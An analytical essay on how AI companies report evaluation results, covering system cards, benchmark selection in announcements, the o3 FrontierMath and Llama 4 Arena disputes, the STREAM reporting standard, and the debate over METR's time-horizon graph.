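Pineau and colleagues heard one objection to code sharing that applies equally to open models. Anyone who runs the original code repeats its mistakes, so rewriting the program from the paper's description can be more informative. Princeton University's list rejects exact repetition as a definition of reproducibility because a result caused by a bug would count as reproducible.

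The four faulty papers on civil war all shared their complete code and data. Rerunning the code would presumably have reproduced the published scores, including the false advantage of 0.14. Kapoor and Narayanan found the errors by reading the code and correcting the analysis.

The same could happen with Heron. If the AI judge flagged only one in three of the answers that would help an attacker, the true rate would be 6%, above the company's threshold. A panel that applied the same judge to the same answers would still get 2%.

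## What company evaluation reports show and leave out

A company usually publishes its own test results the same day it releases a model. Supporters of inside inspection doubt that outsiders can judge the company's claims from this material, however carefully the company writes it. Others think that companies mainly leave out details they could easily supply, and that a common reporting standard would solve much of the problem. The answer depends partly on the claim, since a company benefits from a high score when it wants to show that a model is capable, but from a low score when it wants to show that the model isn't dangerous.

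### What a system card contains

Companies publish evaluation results mainly in release announcements and system cards. The announcement, usually a blog post or press release, shows selected benchmark scores, often next to those of rival models. The system card, which some companies call a model card, is longer and gives much more space to safety.

OpenAI's April 2025 system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, for example, includes a table of the share of replies that were "not unsafe" when users asked for forbidden content, in categories such as threats, violent crime and self-harm. OpenAI also tested the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The jailbreaks came from human testers and an academic collection called StrongReject, and OpenAI concluded that both models resisted them about as well as the older o1. The card also reports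 tests for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity, with OpenAI's judgement of whether the models had crossed its risk thresholds.

Outsiders can roughly check the refusal rates by sending similar requests to the public model. They can't check a biology test this way when its questions are secret and the company ran it on a version without safeguards, so they depend on the card's description.

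In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) observe that many cards look like scientific preprints but omit basic facts about the method. Companies also alter published benchmarks. For the o3 card, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, to use open-ended questions so that it would be harder and more realistic. That is a good reason, but readers can't compare the new score with earlier ones unless they know exactly what changed.

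### The scores in the announcement

Far more people see a model's announcement than its card. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) argue that leading models are now compared largely in press releases and company blogs, where they were once compared in peer-reviewed papers. They collected every benchmark named in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. At least one benchmark was highlighted for 112 of the models, and the announcements named 231 benchmarks altogether.

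| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks that only one developer highlighted | 63.2% |
| Benchmarks that appeared in only one release | 38.5% |
| Releases that included AIME 2025, the most popular benchmark | 46.8% |
| Releases that included the tenth most highlighted benchmark | 24.5% |
| Releases that included the fifteenth | 16.0% |

Developers also describe the same test in different ways. The LiveCodeBench paper presents its benchmark as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the releases that used it did the same. Others listed it under reasoning or agentic ability, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

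Many of the benchmarks come from industry. Companies employed 43.9% of benchmark authors and universities employed 39.0%. For benchmarks published in 2025, the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%. Developers reported their own models' results on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created. None of the 231 benchmarks measured bias, harmful behaviour or resistance to attack, which companies leave to the system card.

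These counts cover a single year, so they can't show how much has moved away from reviewed papers. Some of the fragmentation is also harmless, because the collection includes models that produce images, audio or video, and coding tests don't apply to those. Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks now work largely as "flexible narrative devices" for marketing. The data fit that conclusion but don't show why a company chose a particular test. They do show that a buyer comparing two announcements will often find few tests in common, which makes it easy for both companies to look best.

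### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI unveiled o3 and said it had solved 25.2% of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics. The previous best was 2.0%, according to The Decoder. The problems were new and unpublished, so the result seemed safe from contamination. On the same day, an updated version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support, which earlier versions had not mentioned.

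In January a contractor for Epoch AI complained online that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known of OpenAI's involvement. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It also had the solutions, except those for a set of 50 problems that Epoch AI was still finalising. OpenAI would receive only the questions for that set. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, but admitted that it could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work.

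Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. There is no evidence that it broke this agreement. But a developer who has the answers can inflate a score without training on them, by using the benchmark many times to choose between versions of a model. The 50 reserved problems offer a coarse check on this. A model with a true score of 25% would typically score about 6 points above or below that on 50 problems, so only a large gap between its scores on the two sets would be convincing evidence of inflation.

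OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the model scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it on FrontierMath. That is lower than OpenAI's own result by about four times the standard error of the difference, so chance is a poor explanation. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold or let the model compute for longer. OpenAI may also have used a different set of problems, since an earlier version of the benchmark had 180 problems and Epoch AI's test had 290.

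ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) also reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was a different model from the one it had previewed in December. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and other products, and offered customers less computing per question than the preview had used.

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs benchmarks made of visual puzzles, saw a similar fall in its own results:

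| Model and setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|
| December preview, high compute | 88% |
| December preview, low compute | 76% |
| Released o3, medium reasoning | 53% |
| Released o3, low reasoning | 41% |

ARC Prize had independently verified the December scores, so the preview was much stronger than the product on at least one test that OpenAI did not control. This makes it less likely that the FrontierMath score was invented. Computing power may not explain the whole difference between the preview and the product, because OpenAI said the preview's training included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset.

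OpenAI gave some warning in December, when Mark Chen, its research chief, said on the livestream that o3 reached 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". The chart showed the score as a two-shade bar whose darker part ended below 10%, but OpenAI did not explain the lighter part. An attentive viewer could have guessed that the 25% score took a lot of compute, but not that customers would get a model that scored 10%.

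Epoch AI has since become more open about such arrangements. When xAI paid for an evaluation of its model Grok 4, Epoch AI disclosed the payment beside the results. It also said that it had signed no secrecy agreement and that it publishes its results whatever the score.

### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

A few months later, Meta's launch of Llama 4 led to a similar dispute. In a passage quoted by the blog thezvi, Meta announced a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model. This score put Maverick in second place. But the version that people could download was different, and it ranked 32nd when the Arena added it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

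Arena users see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, so a chatty, well-formatted answer can win votes without being more accurate. The Decoder reports that the experimental version fell from second place to fifth when the Arena corrected for length and formatting. The Arena's operators published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta's announcement contained the word "experimental", but few readers would have understood from it that they couldn't get the model with the advertised score.

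*The Leaderboard Illusion* later named Meta as the company that had tested 27 private versions on the Arena in the month before the Llama 4 launch. The paper also tried to measure the advantage of private testing. Several of the paper's researchers work for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

The researchers first ran a simulation in which a company tests many versions and publishes only the best score. They report the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena, the Arena's operator at the time, objected that the size of the gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

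The researchers also ran two trials on the real Arena. In the first, they entered the same Cohere model twice under different names, and the two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. In the second, two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. LMArena replied that the identical models' confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was noise.

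A company that publishes only its best result still benefits from this noise. Each score in the first trial had a margin of error of roughly 21 points. If a company entered 27 equally good versions, each with that margin and independent errors, the highest score would be about 21 points too high on average. LMArena's figure is smaller because it assumes more votes, and so less noise. Even 11 points could move a model up two or three places in that crowded part of the ranking.

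LMArena's better argument is that private testing helps companies find their best model, and that any lasting gain must come from a real improvement. If Meta had released its winning version, customers would have benefited from the choice. The fall from second place to 32nd looks too large to be luck alone, which suggests that voters did prefer the customised version. Meta's main fault was advertising the score of one model while releasing another.

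The two sides also disagree about fairness. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes private testing as an unstated privilege of a few companies. LMArena says that it published its policy in March 2024, that any developer may submit private versions if there is capacity, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models before release in early 2025. Willison thinks this reply misses the point because the public still never sees the scores of versions that a company discards. Those scores would also show how well the company builds useful models.

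### When a low score is good news

A company that wants a high mathematics score has a strong reason to search for the best scaffold and allow plenty of computing. It has much less reason to do so when it tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because a high score may delay the release or require expensive safeguards.

In 2025, published scores on such tests were often high, and companies seldom explained why the results still indicated safety. OpenAI's system card for o3 warned that its models might soon give beginners real help in making known biological threats, a level OpenAI classed as high risk. On four published tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, o3 did well on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not state what score would have changed its conclusion.

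Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results on this subject for Gemini 2.5 Pro, without human scores for comparison. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 did better than its predecessor on all three of the company's simulated computer networks, but gave no figures. The predecessor had already passed two of the three. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 4 had no dangerous ability in cybersecurity.

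These conclusions may have been right. Making a weapon takes materials, practical skill and persistence as well as knowledge, so a model can outscore experts on a written test and still be of little use to an attacker. A low score on such a test is evidence against the danger, but a high score leaves the question open. A company that reaches such a conclusion about a high-scoring model must therefore be relying on other evidence, and it should describe that evidence in its report.

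A low score is reassuring only if the evaluator tried hard to get a high one. When outsiders repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. A Google DeepMind result on AI research tasks rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. On part of another set of research tasks, Anthropic reported 0.21 for a model that METR had scored at 0.51, though Anthropic warned that the two figures weren't directly comparable. A few striking cases can't show how common such gaps are. The original 5% was no evidence for Meta's conclusion, although that conclusion wasn't necessarily wrong, since the model did not turn out to be dangerous.

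Some of the longer reports from 2026 include more of the reasoning behind their conclusions. Anthropic's February Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6 gave enough detail for METR to dispute particular steps, so the complaint that companies don't explain themselves applies less to it than to the 2025 cards. But METR also had private material, and people who read only the public text would probably not have noticed the miscounted survey answer.

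### STREAM applied to one test

McCaslin and colleagues propose STREAM, a standard for reporting such tests. They developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks about chemical and biological weapons, though most of it would suit other subjects.

Suppose the company behind Heron, the imaginary model from the discussion of tiered disclosure, gives it another test. The questions describe virology experiments that went wrong, and Heron has to give the reason. An AI model marks the answers, and the company compares Heron with human virologists. STREAM would call for 23 pieces of information about this test.

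| What the report should state | What Heron's report might contain |
|---|---|
| **Relevance to the threat** | |
| The ability tested and the threat it relates to | Expert advice to someone whose virus experiments keep failing |
| Results that would confirm or rule out the concern | An average below 40% rules out expert-level advice; no score confirms it |
| A sample question and answer | One harmless question, with Heron's reply |
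| **Construction and scoring** | |
| Number of questions | 150 |
| Type of question and scoring method | Short answers, marked right or wrong |
| Origin and quality control of the marking criteria | Two virologists wrote each answer, and a third checked it |
| The AI model that marked the answers | Its name and version, with no modifications |
| The marking process | The full instructions, with one pass per answer |
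| Comparison with human or other AI markers | Agreement with a virologist on 92 of 100 answers |
| **Elicitation** | |
| Exact version tested | The final version, identical to the released one |
| Safeguards active during the test | None; the company had removed the refusals |
| Prompts, tools and effort | Web search, and the best of three prompts, chosen on separate questions |
| **Model's performance** | |
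| Representative scores | Average 34%, best run 37% |
| Uncertainty and number of runs | Five runs; 95% confidence interval 26% to 42% |
| Results under other conditions | 29% without web search |
| **Human baseline** | |
| Who took part, and how the company recruited them | 30 paid virologists from six universities |
| Their scores, and differences from the model's test | Average 40%; each answered only 15 questions |
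| How the company drew out their best performance | Two hours, web search and a bonus for correct answers |
| **Interpretation** | |
| Conclusion, and its link to the evidence | Heron is less useful than an expert, so standard safeguards are enough |
| What would have disproved it, and any preregistration | An average of 40% or more; not preregistered |
| Forecast for the near future | The next model will probably pass 40% |
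| Time between results and release | Nine days |
| Notable disagreements | One staff biologist thought the result too close to the threshold |

If people had graded the answers, the report would describe the graders, their procedure and how often they agreed. If it had no human baseline, it would explain why and offer another comparison.

Heron's report would meet the STREAM standard, but its conclusion is weak because the confidence interval extends to 42%, so the true score could be above the company's own threshold. STREAM assesses only how well a company reports a test, so readers still have to judge the quality of the test and the conclusion. In an ordinary model card, the company might have written only that Heron "remained below the threshold", and outside readers could not have raised this objection.

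The checklist covers the details of each reported test, but it doesn't require the company to list every test it ran. A company could therefore describe its reassuring tests perfectly and omit the others.

### Collecting what companies have already published

*Evaluation Cards*, the project whose survey of more than 100,000 results appeared earlier, draws on existing sources instead of relying on companies to fill in a new form. Its software combines published results, descriptions of benchmarks and data about models into one record. It flags missing settings, shows whether the developer or an outsider reported each score, and warns when two scores are hard to compare. Researchers and policymakers can view the same record in different ways.

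The project also traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, it records that GPT-5's 99.4% on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as reported by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Another developer's "MATH" score may come from different questions.

Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results, counted by model, benchmark and metric, lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them, such as the temperature or the prompt. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported a result, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of these settings and the developers' contained none. For the typical benchmark, only 10.7% of the documentation the project looks for was available. Some of the missing details may exist in documents the software did not collect, so these figures describe what a reader can easily find rather than everything companies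 published.

*Evaluation Cards* can expose gaps across thousands of models without anyone's cooperation, but it can't recover facts that companies never published. Under STREAM, companies would report facts that only they know, such as how long their staff had to interpret the results.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by Stanford researchers, measures how much companies disclose about their models, including matters unrelated to evaluation. In 2025 the companies it rated scored an average of 40 points out of 100. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which lists OpenAI's marks item by item, includes a point for naming the program that collects web pages for training and explaining how website owners can opt out. A company's total score therefore isn't a reliable guide to how well it describes its safety tests.

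### The companies' case for saying less

Companies have good reasons to withhold some details. Published test questions can help an attacker or end up in training data, and a detailed account of elicitation may reveal methods that rivals would like to copy.

McCaslin and colleagues accept the first of these reasons. They advise companies to leave hazardous details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the report. This resembles the confidential tier of the NeurIPS proposal. That first reason doesn't justify much of what current reports omit, because an attacker learns nothing useful from the number of questions, the number of runs or the margin of error.

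Time pressure is another reason for the omissions. Companies release models on tight commercial schedules, and their staff and outside evaluators often have very little time to test them. A long report could delay a release or take people away from testing. But McCaslin and colleagues have reduced their standard to a three-page template, and an evaluation team already knows most of the answers when it finishes a test. The human baseline takes the most work, but a company can reuse it for the next model.

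Companies can also point out that they sometimes disclose facts against their own interest. ARC Prize reported that OpenAI had confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the one that set the December records, and that the earlier model had been trained on much of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. In the system card for o3, OpenAI also warned of a biological risk that it could have played down.

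These admissions show that companies don't hide every unwelcome finding. But OpenAI chose what to disclose and when, and it did not confirm that o3 had changed until about four months after the announcement. Readers also can't tell from a few candid statements how many other findings stay private.

### What would settle it

When a company claims high ability, independent evaluators could rerun every headline score within a month of release, using only the model version and computing that customers can buy. Epoch AI's comparison of GPQA scores found no significant exaggeration, but the o3 result fell by more than half. A few hundred comparisons would show which case is more typical. If most gaps disappeared once companies named the exact version and its cost per question, better labels would be enough; otherwise, buyers should wait for an outside score.

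An experiment could test how much better reporting would help outsiders judge companies' safety claims. Researchers would prepare an ordinary system-card summary and a full STREAM report for each of 20 dangerous-capability tests. Separate panels of experts would read one or the other and judge whether the company's conclusion followed. Inspectors with inside access would judge the same conclusions from the complete records and repeat the tests with their own elicitation. If the panels with STREAM reports mostly agreed with the inspectors, public reporting could replace much of what an inspection does. If the inspectors often found higher scores or tests that the company had left out, even a complete STREAM report would be a poor substitute for inside access.

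## The dispute over METR's time-horizon graph

METR discloses far more about its time-horizon graph than companies usually do about their own tests. It has published the method, the analysis code and the outcomes of the runs, but it keeps most of the tasks private. The graph plots AI models by release date and by the length of the software tasks they can complete, and the line through the points rises exponentially. The paper behind it passed peer review. Outsiders have since reanalysed the data, and they still disagree about whether the graph measures AI progress well enough to support the forecasts based on it.

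### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the human working time of tasks that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, calculated it as follows:

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If there is no usable time, a researcher estimates the length.
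2. The model attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The length at which the curve passes through 50% is the model's time horizon. METR then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, by release date, to find how long they take to double.

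The curve in the third step is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

where p is the chance of success, t the length of the task, h the 50% time horizon, and β a number that says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half whatever the value of β.

OpenAI's o1, for example, had a horizon of about 39 minutes. In the paper, models' 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that value, the formula gives these predictions for o1:

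| Length of task for a person | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 8 minutes | 80% |
| 39 minutes | 50% |
| 2 hours | 28% |
| 8 hours | 10% |

Real results are more uneven than this. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

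The original study used 170 tasks from three sources.

| Source | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the file most likely to contain a password |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Make a program that fine-tunes a language model run as fast as possible |

The lengths of the longer tasks depend on 286 successful human attempts, known as baselines. METR's own staff supplied another 236 for the very short SWAA tasks, and researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no baseline.

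Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2's horizon at 2 seconds and o3's at 110 minutes, which is nearly 12 doublings in about six years. Their fitted line gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

### From preprint to NeurIPS

METR released the preprint in March 2025 and announced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). In the announcement, METR acknowledged that models could not reliably handle even low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance, and that the link between the measurements and real-world impact was unclear.

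Forecasters adopted the graph within months. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) used it in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* to revise his expectations about artificial general intelligence. He had thought very fast progress might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, and it had not. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The *New York Times* compared the trend to Moore's law. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the graph helped inspire calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

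METR had asked for criticism before the dispute, and it thanked 22 people, including Greenblatt, for comments on drafts of its paper. NeurIPS later accepted the paper, by Kwa and colleagues, for its 2025 main conference track. "Long Tasks" in the announcement became "Long Software Tasks" in the published title, which describes the evidence more accurately.

The argument continued after acceptance. In December 2025, *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that very few tasks determined the results in the range that mattered most for 2025 models. For instance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on tasks of two to four hours was based on only six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests. A company could therefore raise its model's time horizon by training on such contests. The most thorough criticism was published a month later.

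### Witkin's objections

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the graph is beyond repair and that no one can draw meaningful conclusions from it. Thomas Kwa, the METR paper's first author, responded to critics in a January 2026 note for METR, without naming Witkin. He stood by the main result but thought many people had overstated the precision of the measurements and drawn conclusions the evidence didn't fully support.

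Witkin's main complaint is about the people who supplied the human times. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks and ended up with about three successful attempts per task, many by the same individuals. Witkin says nobody can generalise from such a group to all software engineers, let alone to "humans". Kwa concedes that few tasks have many baselines and that top engineers would have been faster, but replies that random errors in individual times largely cancel out in the trend because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000. He doesn't answer the point about recruitment, which is a good objection to the word "humans". However, a skewed sample of engineers distorts the trend only if the resulting error grows or shrinks with task length.

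Witkin also objects that METR paid the baseliners $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by working slowly. Kwa's note does not discuss this, but the incentives were less one-sided than Witkin suggests. The fastest person to complete a task received a bonus equal to the hourly rate times the average time for the task. At $75 an hour and an average of four hours, the bonus is $300, while taking an extra hour earns $75. With only about three people competing, hurrying could easily pay better. Kwa and colleagues report that the payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up so they could move on to other tasks. Nobody has repeated the baselines with a fixed fee, so the net effect is unknown.

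Contamination is also a concern, because about 34% of the full HCAST collection has public solutions, which models may have seen in training. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks in METR's study. Of those, eleven had public solutions and another ten had public tasks. Kwa did not answer this directly in the note either, but METR later tested the effect of leaving out public tasks.

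Witkin's most striking evidence comes from the appendix of METR's own paper. METR gave some real problems from its software to outside contractors and compared their times with those of the staff who maintained that software. The maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. On one problem, which required short comments in ten files, a maintainer took five minutes and a contractor took 93. Witkin concludes that METR's human times are inflated, and that the models' time horizons are too.

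The comparison covers only four problems, but METR accepts the main point. On its page of current results, it acknowledges that the human times are probably too long for professionals doing equivalent work in their own jobs, and recommends thinking of a new hire or freelancer. Kwa and colleagues also found that the contractors' times predicted the models' success on these problems much better than the maintainers' times did. A two-hour horizon is therefore reasonable as a comparison with someone who has never seen the code, though it would be badly misleading as a comparison with the person who wrote it.

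Witkin is also right that METR's confidence intervals leave out errors in the human times. METR calculates the intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeating the analysis thousands of times on random resamples of the tasks and runs, but it keeps the human times fixed. Witkin expects intervals that included this error to be enormous, and believes nobody could calculate them properly from such a sample.

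Kwa answers that the published intervals are already very wide and that METR intends them to be taken seriously. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa says he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. This is a good answer to readers who treat the points on the graph as exact, but it doesn't answer Witkin, because a wide interval can still leave out a source of error.

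Finally, Witkin complains that the tasks are unrealistic. Every task is scored automatically, and hardly any penalise a single mistake. On the half of the longer tasks that METR rated messiest, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time. Kwa largely agrees, and adds that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by sight. METR counters that success rose at a similar pace on the messier tasks. This supports the claim of rapid progress, but not using the horizons as a guide to ordinary jobs.

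### Can bad human times spoil the trend?

METR's supporters often reply that inflated human times would move every point on the graph up by the same amount and leave the doubling time unchanged. Witkin rejects this because the errors may differ between short and long tasks. A specialist can hardly be much faster than a novice on a ten-second task, but may finish a "ten-hour" task in two hours.

The size of this effect depends on the period. From GPT-2 to o3, horizons rose about 3,300-fold, or 11.7 doublings. If METR's figure for o3 were five times too high and its figure for GPT-2 were correct, the true rise would be about 660-fold, or 9.4 doublings. Progress would still be exponential and fast, but the doubling time would be nearly nine months instead of seven.

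The same kind of error matters much more for claims about a recent acceleration. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, a horizon of 320 minutes. That implies a doubling every 3.7 months. If the figure for Opus 4.5 were twice the true value, the doubling time would be 6.4 months, close to the old pace. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with this concern. It is serious because METR had measured how long humans took on only 5 of the 31 tasks in the new set that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

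### What METR found in its own data

*Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or a model could cheat. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2019 barely changed, but the one since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the difference mainly to the choice of tasks. The interval for Opus 4.5 narrowed to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes.

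In March 2026 METR removed a regularization penalty that its software had included by mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The penalty had flattened the fitted curves and so raised the strongest models' horizons. The NeurIPS paper had described the trend as insensitive to regularization. That was reasonable for the models it covered, but newer models succeeded at most of the tasks, so their horizons depended more on the shape of the curve than on the data.

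Alexander Barry then examined the analysis's other choices in a research note for METR (2026). He focused on Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model at the time, whose official horizon was about 12 hours.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use only the tasks that METR has kept private | Falls to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Pretend that the model passed every task under 15 minutes | Falls to about 9 hours |
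| Use other reasonable curves | Falls by up to 35% |
| Adjust for random error in the human times | Probably falls by 25–40%, but very uncertain |

In the second row, better performance leads to a lower score, which looks absurd. Opus 4.6 failed a few very easy tasks, and a steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability. The fitting procedure therefore flattened the curve, which moved the 50% crossing to a longer task. Without those failures, the curve would be steeper and cross 50% at a shorter task.

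The first row is relevant to Witkin's concern about contamination. For most models, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by only 5–10%, and sometimes raised it. Opus 4.6's horizon fell much more, almost entirely because this removed its high scores on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. But METR counted only 28 of 157 HCAST tasks (18%) as public, while Witkin cites 34% as having public solutions, so the check probably left in some of the tasks that worry him.

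Barry also measured how much the human times vary. He estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The longest estimates are likely to be long partly because of these errors, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR thinks. But he considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of this, and most of his alternatives stayed within METR's published intervals.

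### What outsiders found

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated each task's difficulty from the models' successes and failures.

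The line was nearly straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for the models than a two-minute one. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the graph. The corrections mainly affect GPT-4-era models, some of whose new estimates fall outside METR's intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide.

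Nguyen and Fithian's analysis also gives METR some unexpected support. They calculated a general ability score for each model without converting difficulty into human time. After rescaling, the scores were almost identical to METR's original estimates. The graph thus seems to track ability on these tasks well, even where the label in minutes is wrong. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth, but they took the human times as given, so their results can't resolve Witkin's complaints about the baseliners.

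*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) addressed that question on 29 November. METR had treated each human time as known precisely. The reanalysis accounted for uncertainty from the small number of human attempts, the failed attempts and the guessed times, and carried it through to the horizons and the trend. AI wrote nearly all the code, which suggests that such checks are becoming easier for anyone who has the data.

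| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Doubling time | Moves by less than 10% in every variation |
| Confidence intervals of the horizons | 14% wider |
| Horizons, if every human time is off in the same direction by the typical difference between people | Shift by a factor of 2.3, up or down |
| Horizons, if failed human attempts count | 28–47% higher |

Witkin expected the missing error to be enormous. The second row contradicts him, at least on random error, but the third row supports him on bias. A reported horizon of five hours could be anywhere from about two to eleven and a half hours, depending on who supplied the human times.

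The last row describes a bias in the opposite direction from most of his criticisms. METR calculates a task's length only from the people who completed it, even if several engineers failed. This makes hard tasks look shorter and the models look weaker. Failures were common. By the method METR applies to AI, the baseliners would have a 50% horizon of only about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low, since people often failed because they gave up or lacked the right expertise.

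ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger engineers tended to take the harder tasks, because METR has not released the necessary data. If they did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the times for easy ones, and the doubling time could change.

### Forecasts and reliability

Even if the trend has been sound so far, forecasts based on it could be wrong. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four plausible growth curves to METR's data. All four matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR's original paper compared exponential growth with two alternatives and found it a much better fit, but a few years of data can't rule out every curve that starts to bend later.

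Moss also argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten, whereas Barry's alternative curves at most doubled them. This disagreement matters to anyone who wants to delegate work, because a 50% success rate is too low for most purposes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests that a model may fail at a steady rate as tasks get longer. If so, a model with a 50% horizon of 110 minutes would have a 99% horizon of about a minute and a half. METR's logistic curve, with the value of β used above, gives about half a minute. Both figures are extrapolations, and Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied, almost error-free tasks in each range of lengths.

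By spring 2026, even the 50% horizons of the best models were hard to measure. In January, Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR's corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 was already around 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, didn't take the number literally but still concluded that her forecast was much too conservative. In May, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

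### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November, two weeks after its redacted study of Anthropic, METR published new results with much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Cotra had given only a one-in-five chance that horizons would exceed 40 hours, about a working week, by the end of 2026.

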